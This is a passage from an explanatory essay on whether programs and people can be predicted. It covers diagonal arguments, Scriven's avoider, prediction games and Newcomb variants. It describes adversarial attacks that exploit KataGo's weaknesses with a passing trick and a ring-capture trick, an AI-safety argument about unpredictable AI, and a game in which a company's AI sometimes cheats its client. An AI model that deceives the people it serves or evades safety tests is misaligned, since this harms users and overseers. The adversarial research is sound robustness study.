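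The five-state record machine shows one of the difficulties, because someone can predict its running time from fourteen calculations that leave out most of its head's movements. A defender could answer that the calculations preserve what matters, since the machine works through the same sequence of numbers on its tape. But that answer depends on which features of a process count as relevant, and nobody knows which ones do for a human brain.

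Even if the conjecture is true, it would not set people apart from programs, because it is about programs. It also would not make people hard to predict in the everyday sense, because it concerns exact reproduction. A friend who knew John's habits might often guess his breakfast without simulating anything.

### The reply that real computers have finite memory

One objection is that real computers, unlike Turing machines, have finite memory. A program with n bits of state can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns, it will loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle. The predictor can find out without storing past states by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, until one stops or both are in the same state.

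The reply is correct but of little use, because 2ⁿ grows so fast. For 1,000 bits, the amount of memory that Turing may have meant in 1950, the limit is about 10³⁰¹ steps. A computer that took 10¹⁸ steps a second could go through all the states of a program with 84 bits of memory in a year, but it would need about 3 × 10²⁷⁵ years for a program with 1,000 bits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits.

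A program can have a huge number of possible states and still be easy to predict. One that counts from 0 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 and then stops would take longer than anyone could wait, but its last number is obvious from the start. A harder program to predict is one that tries every 128-bit key in order, stops at the first one that fits three outputs of a pseudorandom function, and prints it. This program needs little memory and will certainly stop, but predicting what it will print requires finding the key, which no feasible amount of computing can do if the function is secure.

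Nobody has proved that every general method must be slow. Suppose a method could always determine whether a program with n bits of memory halts, in time that grew only as a fixed power of n and the program's length. Then P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, would equal PSPACE, the class it can solve with memory that grows that way and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved that either.

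On a 16-gigabyte laptop, a simple Antihydra program would run out of memory and crash before meeting its stopping condition. The number x grows by about 0.585 binary digits with each application of the rule, so it would fill the laptop's memory after roughly 235 billion applications. The simulation has already gone past that point without meeting the stopping condition. The laptop would take thousands of years to reach the crash, assuming it kept working that long.

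## A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted

Antihydra is hard to predict because it may run forever. Other machines act instantly and are easy to understand, but anyone who has to tell them what they will do will be wrong.

### A box with two lights

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one:

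```
box(prediction):
    if prediction = "green": flash red
    else: flash green
```

Ismael calls any machine that takes in a prediction of its next act and does the opposite a counterpredictive device. This one contains nothing random, and a beginner could build it. Even if the predictor has the full code and unlimited time, it can enter only two predictions, and both will be wrong. The outcome depends on whether the target receives the prediction before it acts, which is not one of the five parts of a prediction.

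If P is the prediction and A is the act, with 0 for red and 1 for green, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the wiring makes A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) present the problem in much this way in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. They then imagine a predictor that enters 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer, so the box will flash green. Everyone, including the predictor, can work this out in advance, but if the predictor entered 1, the box would flash red and the prediction would be false.

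An observer who writes "green" on paper and keeps it folded will be right. If an electrician swaps two wires, the box will flash whichever light anyone predicts, so every announced prediction will come true.

### The halting problem

The same construction proves the best-known limit on predicting programs. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a program `halts(p, x)` that always answered correctly, "yes" if program p stops on input x and "no" if it runs forever. Anyone could then write this:

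```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes": repeat forever
    else: stop
```

Here p is the code of some program, and `contrary` uses `halts` to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. When `contrary` is given its own code, it runs forever if `halts` returns "yes" and stops if `halts` returns "no". Either result is wrong, so no version of `halts` can be correct for every program.

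*Computational Theory of Biological Function I* (Maimon, 2018) gives a version in which the predictor is called PREDICT and the program that defeats it is called SPITE. SPITE contains a copy of PREDICT, so it can compute the prediction itself without being told.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, for a reason that a table makes clear. Each row is a program, each column is the code of one of those programs, and the entry shows what happens when the program receives that code:

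| | Code of program 1 | Code of program 2 | Code of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs forever | stops |
| Program 2 | stops | **stops** | runs forever |
| Program 3 | runs forever | stops | **runs forever** |

`contrary` reverses the bold entries on the diagonal, so it runs forever on the first two codes and stops on the third. It differs from every row in at least one place, so it is not in the table. If the table lists all programs, then `contrary` is not a program, but it would be one if `halts` were.

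Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

The proof works like this for the property of replying "green" to every input. To find out whether a program p stops on input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then replies "green". If p stops on x, the new program replies "green" to every input. Otherwise it never replies. A program that could always detect this property would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as how long it is, or whether a program stops within a million steps, which we can check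 by running it for that many steps.

### One method for all programs

These theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program, but they do not identify a program that every method gets wrong. For the halting problem, no such program can exist. Every program either stops on a given input or doesn't, so either a predictor that always says it stops or one that always says it doesn't is right about it. This is true even of Antihydra, though nobody knows which of the two predictors is right.

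Now suppose that `halts` returns "don't know" if it has no answer after a billion steps, and that any other answer it returns is correct. When `contrary` receives its own code, `halts` returns "don't know", so `contrary` takes the second branch and stops. A second predictor with a much higher limit could determine this by simulating the run. Someone could then build a new `contrary` around the second predictor, a third predictor could predict that one, and so on.

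The program with more computing time wins each round. Maimon notes that SPITE is slightly larger than the predictor inside it and takes a little longer to run. So `contrary` does not show that a program can escape a more powerful predictor, if "more powerful" means having more time. For any fixed number of steps, a predictor that has the code and enough extra time can replay the program.

The theorems also don't show how many programs are hard to predict. The researchers who found the fifth busy beaver number determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, which is consistent with Turing's proof because their list was finite. Engineers routinely prove that a particular program stops, for instance by showing that each pass through its loop reduces a counter that cannot go below zero.

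The theorems also don't rule out successful predictions made in secret, because writing `contrary` requires a copy of the predictor, or at least a way to use it. When the predictor and target have to guess each other's methods, the outcome depends on factors such as how much each can compute.

### Popper and MacKay

The philosophical debate began with people and physics, and only later turned to boxes with lights. In 1950 Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* that even a machine obeying Newton's laws could not fully predict itself. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise it, part of his case is roughly this:

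1. To predict its own future, a machine needs a complete description of itself.
2. Producing that description is one of the things the machine does, so the description can never include all of its own production.
3. Therefore no machine can completely predict its own future.

The first premise is too strong. A program can contain its own code, so a deterministic machine could calculate its later states from that code and a description of an earlier state. However, if it did this by simulating itself step by step, it would also have to simulate its own simulating, so the simulation could never get ahead of the machine. The machine could still predict a good deal about itself by other means. For example, a computer with a backup scheduled for midnight can correctly report at noon what it will be doing at midnight.

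Popper's other argument uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He considers a machine that must predict whether it will later be able to answer whether the information it then has is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

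Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. The red and green box shows that failed prediction doesn't imply indeterminism, since the box is deterministic and its predictors still fail. Takács also reports Popper's remark that once the target has information about the predictor, the target's behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to predict itself. This explains well why the box's predictors fail.

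Donald MacKay, who wrote about brains and machines, developed a different argument from 1960 onwards, which concerns what a person can believe about their own choice:

1. A person's beliefs are part of the state of their brain.
2. If the person comes to believe a prediction of their choice, their brain changes, and the prediction may no longer fit it.
3. A prediction is true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it.
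4. Therefore no prediction of a free choice is true before the person chooses.

The first two premises are plausible, but the argument depends on the third, which is hard to accept. If a friend writes "tea" on a card and hides it, and you then choose tea, the prediction was true, even if you would have chosen coffee after seeing the card. Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay's standard requires a future act to be independent of earlier events that in fact help cause it. The argument therefore shows only that learning of a prediction can make it false, which is also true of the box.

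### Scriven's hidden assumption

Michael Scriven wanted a stronger conclusion. Psychologists already knew that they could not safely announce every prediction to the person it concerned. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that in some situations they could not even make a correct prediction in private. As he put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." His argument has three premises:

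1. The person chooses rationally and is able to take any of the options.
2. The person wants above all to make the prediction false.
3. The person knows all the information the predictor is using, and has the means to calculate what follows from it before choosing.

Suppose the information implies that the person will turn left. The person can work this out too, and turns right. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all, so the predictor has no rational way to foresee the choice. Reversing the answer at the last moment doesn't help, because the person can calculate that reversal as well.

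In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this argument needs a further premise. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough time to finish its calculation. The person, whom they call the avoider, also needs enough time to repeat that calculation. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once.

Suppose the predictor's calculation takes 1,000 steps. The avoider must repeat it and then do the opposite, which takes a few more steps, say 1,010 in total. But if the predictor works by following everything the avoider does, it needs at least 1,010 steps, so it could not have finished in 1,000. Giving the predictor more time only lengthens the calculation that the avoider must repeat. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the prediction is right. If the predictor runs out of time, it can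 only guess.

Scriven's mistake is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any avoider, some predictor could do enough, and for any predictor, some avoider could do enough. It can also mean that a predictor and an avoider could both do enough against each other, which doesn't follow from the first meaning. Similarly, when two people each write down a number, either could write the larger one, but they can't both do so.

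Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no time limit, who puts off choosing until the calculation is finished. If the predictor has no limit either, both calculate forever.

Lewis and Richardson's reply refutes Scriven's claim that some people are unpredictable in principle, whoever is predicting. They accept the weaker claim that every predictor fails against some avoider, which has the same form as the halting theorem. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, the reply fails if the predictor must announce the prediction at a fixed time. For example, a box that receives the prediction at 11:59 needs only enough time to operate a switch before noon. So Scriven's argument works for announced predictions, but few psychologists doubted that people could defy those. It fails for secret predictions, which interested him most.

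Scriven also infers that if the predictor cannot derive the choice, the information does not imply it. This does not follow, because an outsider with the same information could work out both the prediction and the choice, and keep quiet. Scriven replies that the person may want to prove the outsider wrong too, and may know what the outsider knows. But he concedes that a person can defy only one fewer predictor at once than there are options. With two lights, if one predictor enters "red" and another enters "green", one of them will be right.

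### Announcing the odds

Scriven thought that a forecaster could not avoid the problem by announcing odds. If the forecast is that someone will choose the first of two options r% of the time, that person can choose it (100 − r)% of the time instead. But when r is 50, the two percentages are the same, so the forecast comes true.

The box has the same weakness. If a predictor tosses a fair coin to decide what to enter, the box will flash red and green half the time each. The predictor's entries then have the same odds as the lights, although every entry is wrong. Maimon proves a general version of this. If a program is practically certain to stop and does nothing but run the predictor and react to its answers, some random predictor will give answers with the same odds as the program's output.

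To defeat such a predictor, a program has to examine how the predictor works. Maimon's program runs the predictor with every possible sequence of coin tosses, finds which of two answers the predictor gives less often, and outputs that answer. The predictor is then wrong at least about half the time. Defeating a predictor that takes N steps this way needs about N × 2ᴺ steps, which is more than 10³² for N = 100, but Maimon suspects that a much faster method exists.

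Published election forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Herbert Simon proved that a pollster can sometimes still publish a correct forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but loses half a point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%, because some of her supporters stay at home. A published forecast of 60% would lower her share to 55%. A forecast of 56.7% would be correct, because it would lower her share by about 3.3 points, to 56.7%.

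Scriven objected that voters may react suddenly at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. If a candidate gets 45% whenever the poll puts her level or ahead and 55% whenever it puts her behind, no published figure can be right. The electorate then behaves like the box, even if no voter wants to prove the pollster wrong.

### What determinism fixes

The box still seems to raise a problem for determinism. In a deterministic world, the past settles which light will flash. A computer that knew enough about the past should therefore be able to predict it, yet whatever prediction it enters is wrong. Ismael's solution begins with the point that, under determinism, the laws fix the future only given the total state of the world, and nothing inside the world can have that information.

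In Newton's physics, the reason is that however many stars and planets a predictor has recorded, the laws allow another, unrecorded body whose pull would change the outcome. The predictor would also have to know that its record was complete, and no amount of observation can establish that.

According to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, which limits both what can affect an event and what a predictor can find out beforehand. Suppose that at 11:59 a predictor tries to predict for certain what will happen in its room at noon. Anything within one light-minute, about 18 million kilometres, could affect the room by then. But at 11:59 the predictor can only see the edge of that region as it was at 11:58, so it would have no warning of a burst of radiation that left the edge at 11:59 and reached the room at noon.

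Starting from an earlier moment doesn't help. To calculate what happens at noon from the state of the world at 11:00, the predictor would need to know how everything within 60 light-minutes was at 11:00. But by 11:59, light that left at 11:00 has arrived only from places within 59 light-minutes. Light from the remaining shell, which is one light-minute thick, arrives during the last minute, too late for the prediction. A shell like this will be missing however far back the predictor starts.

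This is a good argument against certainty, but it has little effect on ordinary prediction. Astronomers can forecast eclipses many years ahead because unexpected objects from the missing shell are rare and usually too small to matter. Ismael also says that events in the shell are not yet fixed at 11:59, because relativity gives no objective time order between them and the prediction. That interpretation is disputable, but the argument works without it, since the information cannot arrive in time either way.

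Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor perfect information about the world and unlimited computing power, and it still cannot enter a correct prediction, so missing information doesn't explain its failure either. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) reaches a similar result mathematically. It proves that no intellect inside even a clockwork universe could reliably predict that universe's future. The proof holds even if the universe has only finitely many states, and even if the intellect can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

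The second half of Ismael's solution fills this gap by noting that the prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so a predictor cannot calculate the flash without first settling what it will predict. Ismael gives a shorter example with the same structure, in which someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no", and both "yes" and "no" would be false. For the same reason, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself.

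This problem does not arise when a prediction has little effect on its target. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter's orbit, which an astronomer's calculation disturbs far too little to matter.

### A stubborn person and a box

If a friend says that you will order paella, you can order something else. The box also does the opposite of what is predicted, and does so more reliably, so your choice doesn't support the claim that people are less predictable than programs. Scriven, although interested in human behaviour, remarked that the wish to defy predictions is easy to program into a computer.

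Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, draw the opposite conclusion from a diagonal argument. They suppose that some algorithm can predict any agent's choice between 0 and 1, then construct an agent that reverses whatever the algorithm predicts. This is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists. They suggest that free will involves something beyond physics, which sets conscious beings apart from automatons. But their agent is itself a program that runs the algorithm and swaps 0 and 1, so if the argument showed that people had something beyond physics, it would show the same of `contrary`.

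Ismael also separates defiance from the idea, which Seth Lloyd has defended, that people feel free because no method can predict a decision faster than the person can make it. Even if someone found a much faster method and told you its prediction, you could do the opposite. So even when a faster method can predict a decision, it can still be impossible to announce that decision correctly to the person making it.

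People recognise predictions in many more forms than the box can. An insurer's refusal to cover a bad driver implies a forecast of another accident, and Scriven notes that the driver may respond by taking more care, which would make the forecast false. A machine would need far more elaborate software to detect that it had received a prediction, but reversing the prediction would then take one more line of code.

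Defiance does not always make someone hard to predict. If a person always does the opposite of what is predicted, an onlooker who knows this and hears the prediction can perfectly predict the person's choice between two options. Someone who defies predictions only when in the mood is harder to predict, but so is a box that uses a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed to determine whether it flashes the predicted light.

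## Whether the more powerful program wins a guessing game

The box with two lights always wins because it receives each prediction before it acts. A fairer contest removes that advantage. In each round, one program, the evader, picks 0 or 1 while another, the predictor, guesses the pick. Each program then receives the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if it guessed correctly, and otherwise the evader wins.

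A side that chooses by tossing a fair coin every round wins half the rounds in the long run, whatever the other side does. Deterministic programs can't choose at random, so each has to work out the other's method or hide its own. If the informal argument is right, the more powerful program should win.

### Sequences that defeat a given predictor

The simplest evader ignores the guesses and writes out a fixed sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how well a predictor with unlimited time, memory and data can do against such evaders. A predictor here is a program that reads the digits so far and always returns a guess. As in Gold's standard, it learns a sequence if every guess is right from some round on. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out.

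For any sequence that a program can write, some predictor never makes a mistake. It contains a copy of the program, counts the digits so far and runs the program to get the next one. This method, called replay, needs a predictor only a few instructions longer than its target. If early mistakes are allowed, a predictor can be far simpler than its target. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random binary digits followed by zeros forever, its shortest program is usually about a million bits long, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth digit.

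However, for every predictor there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. To build it, we take the predictor's first guess, write down the opposite digit, give the predictor that digit, and repeat for each later guess. For example, a predictor might find the last earlier occurrence of the latest digit and guess the digit that followed it, or guess 0 if there is no earlier occurrence.

| Round | Digits so far | Guess | Digit written |
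|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1101 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 11011 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 110110 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1101100 | 0 | 1 |

In round 5, for instance, the latest digit is a 1. The previous 1 came in round 2, and a 0 followed it, so the predictor guesses 0. From round 4 on, the sequence repeats 1100 forever and the predictor is always wrong. A different predictor that guesses the opposite of the digit two places back would be right in every round from the fifth.

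This is the diagonal argument again. The program that writes the sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions that reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Tossing coins wouldn't help the predictor much, for the same reason as with Maimon's program.

Legg's main theorem follows quickly. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It fails on some sequence whose complexity exceeds its own by at most a constant c. That sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity is greater than n − c.

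A predictor of about this size does exist. It stores one number, h, which is the number of programs up to n bits long that write digits forever. To make a guess, it runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have written enough digits, then follows one that matches the sequence so far. After enough rounds, only the h programs that never stop are left, and the wrong ones have already failed to match the sequence. Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. But someone would have to supply h, because no short program can calculate it for a large n. Such a program would give us a short predictor, which the theorem rules out.

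Beyond a certain n, which Legg puts at around 1,000, the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove that any particular program is such a predictor. If they were, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some program is such a predictor, then output that program. The short program would then be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because such predictors have no short description.

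In these theorems, "more powerful" means containing more information, and extra speed can't make up for having less. But the sequences that defeat all short predictors also take an extremely long time to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence whose evader reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then predicts the next digit using the first program in alphabetical order whose output matches the digits so far.

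In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard compares this with Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Since 2ⁿ passes that number at around n = 400, the short predictor could learn any sequence that anything in the universe could generate. This is close to the informal argument's "in principle" conclusion. In practice, once the predictor had seen 199 digits, its next guess would take more than 10¹²⁰ steps.

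### A contest between programs that watch each other

Hibbard's own game lets the evader react to the guesses. He proves that either side can win if it has a large enough advantage in computing time. For any computable limit f(n), increasing with n, on the number of steps a program may take in round n, there is a predictor that wins every round from some point on against any evader that keeps to the limit, and an evader that does the same against any predictor that keeps to it.

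After n rounds, the winning predictor runs every evader program of up to n bits, feeding each one the predictor's own past guesses. It discards any program that is too slow or that would have played differently in an earlier round, then guesses the next move of the first program left. Once n is large enough, the real opponent is always among those left. Each wrong program ahead of it can then cause at most one more mistake, because the predictor discards a program after it gives a wrong move. The winning evader does the same with predictor programs and plays the opposite of the guess it expects. The two results don't conflict, because each winner takes longer than the time limit its opponents keep to.

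Hibbard calls this a computational resources arms race. But his proof requires one side to be able to simulate every possible opponent, and each additional bit of program length doubles the number of opponents. Hibbard's predictor would beat an evader that picked its digits with a secure pseudorandom function, but no realistic advantage in speed would help a predictor do this.

To test more modest programs, Hibbard had two of them learn each other's patterns of play from lookup tables of past rounds. The size of a program's table represented its resources, and it grew when the program won a round and shrank when it lost. Both programs occasionally made a random choice. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually got all the resources and kept them, but neither could do this when Hibbard made the random choices more frequent. The experiments suggest that a larger table helps, but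 giving the winner of each round more table space made a runaway victory much more likely.

### When running forever counts as an answer

Neither role has a built-in advantage in Hibbard's game. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) describes a version in which the predictor, called the pursuer, can always win without being more powerful than the evader. Both sides may use any program and take any amount of time. Before each round, they see only a record of which rounds the pursuer has lost. A program plays 1 if it stops and accepts the record, and 0 otherwise, including when it never stops.

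The pursuer numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it has lost n rounds so far, it does whatever program n would do with the same record. If program n runs forever, so does the pursuer, and both count as playing 0. Each loss moves the pursuer on to the next program. If the evader is program x, the pursuer can lose at most x rounds, because after x losses it copies the evader exactly.

The evader loses if it tries to simulate the pursuer and do the opposite. When the pursuer reaches the evader's number, it simulates the evader, which simulates the pursuer, and so on, so neither ever stops. Both digits are then 0, and the pursuer wins. The evader can't adapt the pursuer's method either, because it would have to play 1 exactly when the program it was simulating ran forever, and no program can always detect that.

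When Brand and Dowe require every program to stop, the pursuer's advantage disappears, because no procedure can list exactly the programs that always stop. Whatever program one side chooses, the other has a program that wins every round from some point on. The same is nearly true if a side chooses its program at random. Brand and Dowe compare this with a contest to name the highest number, in which no choice is best.

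The results differ because the games have different rules about time. Hibbard's players must answer in every round, and the winner is the one with enough computing resources to simulate the other. Brand and Dowe's pursuer doesn't need that advantage, because it is allowed to never answer if the evader never answers. Nobody could referee that game, since a player that has not answered yet might still answer 1. The guarantee is also weak in practice, because a 1,000-bit evader might have a number around 10³⁰¹.

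### How a weak Go program beat KataGo

Programs of very different strength have played each other at the board game Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is far stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue.

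Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo, in its own search, predicted the adversary's moves as if the adversary played like KataGo.

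The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a second one against the improved version.

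The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary examined only 600 positions per move, and training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

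Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. No single scale of strength can rank the three, because each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won one game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat several other strong Go programs.

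In December 2022, Wu began to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost nothing, but it recovered after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, to see whether the type of network was to blame. The table shows how well attacks using the ring did, with a newly trained or retrained attacker for each version:

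| Target | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended version. It won 81% of games when its target examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the target examined 4,096. They suspect that the weakness arises because KataGo learns only from games against itself. Their newest target dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from these results whether the KataGo of 2026 still has the weakness.

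KataGo had more training and searched much further ahead, but the adversary had better access to its opponent. It could practise against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. It only had to predict that one program, while Hibbard's winner has to be ready for every possible opponent. It could also win by finding one kind of position in which KataGo reliably made a terrible mistake, without reverse-engineering the whole program.

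### When it pays not to predict

The adversary benefited from predicting its opponent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, having the option to simulate the opponent never leaves a player worse off in equilibrium. A game is in equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In other games, the option can leave the simulating player worse off.

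In one example, prediction helps both sides. Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company split a $50,000 profit. If it isn't, the company takes the whole $150,000. She has no reason to trust it, so there is no deal. That changes if she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. In one equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time, so simulating the AI saves Alice an average of $7,000, the same as it costs. She simulates it five times in six, so cheating earns the company an average of a sixth of $150,000, or $25,000, which is what it would earn by being honest. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

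In another example, the ability to predict costs the predictor money. The first number in each cell is the predictor's payoff and the second is the target's:

| | Target plays left | Target plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Predictor plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, the target plays left, because left gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The predictor therefore plays down and gets 2. But if the target knows that the predictor will foresee its move and choose the best reply, it plays right, because right will bring it 2 and left only 1. The predictor then gets 1 instead of 2.

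The same thing can happen in bargaining. Suppose two people each write down a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, and each receives that amount only if the total is at most 10. Someone who knows that the other person is a perfect predictor can write 9, and the predictor's best reply is 1.

Gary Drescher's puzzle "agent simulates predictor" is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the agent can calculate the prediction before choosing. Whether the closed box is full or empty, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work out by general reasoning that such an agent always takes both, so it leaves the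 closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that took only the closed box could have got $1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with agents and predictors that search for mathematical proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search without a time limit. The other uses ZFC, a much stronger set of axioms, but can only consider proofs up to a certain length. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its choices brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then each smaller amount in turn. It makes the first choice for which it finds a proof.

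If the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor, it can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor proves that it will, and therefore that taking one box earns a million. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and gets the money. If the agent has the longer search instead, it can check the predictor's entire calculation and treat the closed box's contents as fixed. Taking both boxes then always looks better, and the predictor can prove that the agent will take both.

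The agent that loses has more computing time, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor reasons correctly. A comment on the post suggests that an agent in this position may be right to take both boxes. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* objects that the prediction depends partly on how the agent decides, and not only on what it decides as in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can only predict agents below a certain level of complexity.

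Even if either objection is right, the agent does not get its million. It would get the money if its designer had built it to take one box regardless of what it calculated, and the predictor could verify this. The extra computing power would then do no harm, because the agent would not act on the result.

### Whether intelligence makes a system harder to predict

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on AI safety, suggest that a system becomes harder to predict as it becomes more intelligent. If a much simpler system can easily predict what another system will do, they say, the second system is arguably not so intelligent. They don't base this on the halting problem, because an argument from the halting problem would also show that nobody can build a reliable calculator.

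They start from the premise that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before it has finished deliberating. Suppose someone had a method for predicting whether a highly intelligent AI would do anything harmful. They assume that such a method must be simpler than the AI, so the AI could run it on itself. The AI would then know in advance how some of its deliberations would end, which contradicts the premise. They conclude that no such method exists.

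Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no proof of the premise, and it seems too strong. A person can be sure they will refuse a bad offer before considering every reason against it. A safety test also needs to predict only whether the outcome will be harmful, and a very high probability may be enough. The assumption that the method must be simpler than the AI is also doubtful. The predictor in Legg's first result contains its whole target and is slightly longer. An outside predictor with more computing time could replay the AI under test conditions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider might predict a deliberation from detailed knowledge of someone's brain. Their argument therefore rules out, at most, a method that is both simple and certain.

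They argue more convincingly that we can't be sure what a trained system has learned to pursue without predicting what it will do. This is their reply to the idea that nobody needs to predict a Go program's moves because its goal is to win and it is good at winning. Even KataGo's skill is an unreliable guide to whether it will win. Anyone who relied on that skill would have predicted the wrong winner in 97% of the games against the adversary, although a spectator who had watched a few of those games could have predicted the result of nearly all the rest.

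## How well people are predicted in games and in daily life

The contest between an evader and a predictor is an old children's game called matching pennies, which people have played against machines since the 1950s. It is a simple test of whether people are less predictable than programs, because a program with a good pseudorandom generator and a secret seed would lose only half the rounds in the long run.

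### The mind-reading machines of Bell Labs

David Hagelbarger built one of the first such machines from relays at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The summary of his paper *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) presents the machine as a step towards computers that could adapt to telephone customers' changing needs. In each round, the machine tried to predict the person's choice and won if it was right.

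*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine chose. It kept track of whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last round, which gave eight possible situations. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or changing would have won earlier. If the machine had won the last two times it was in the same situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of the two, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

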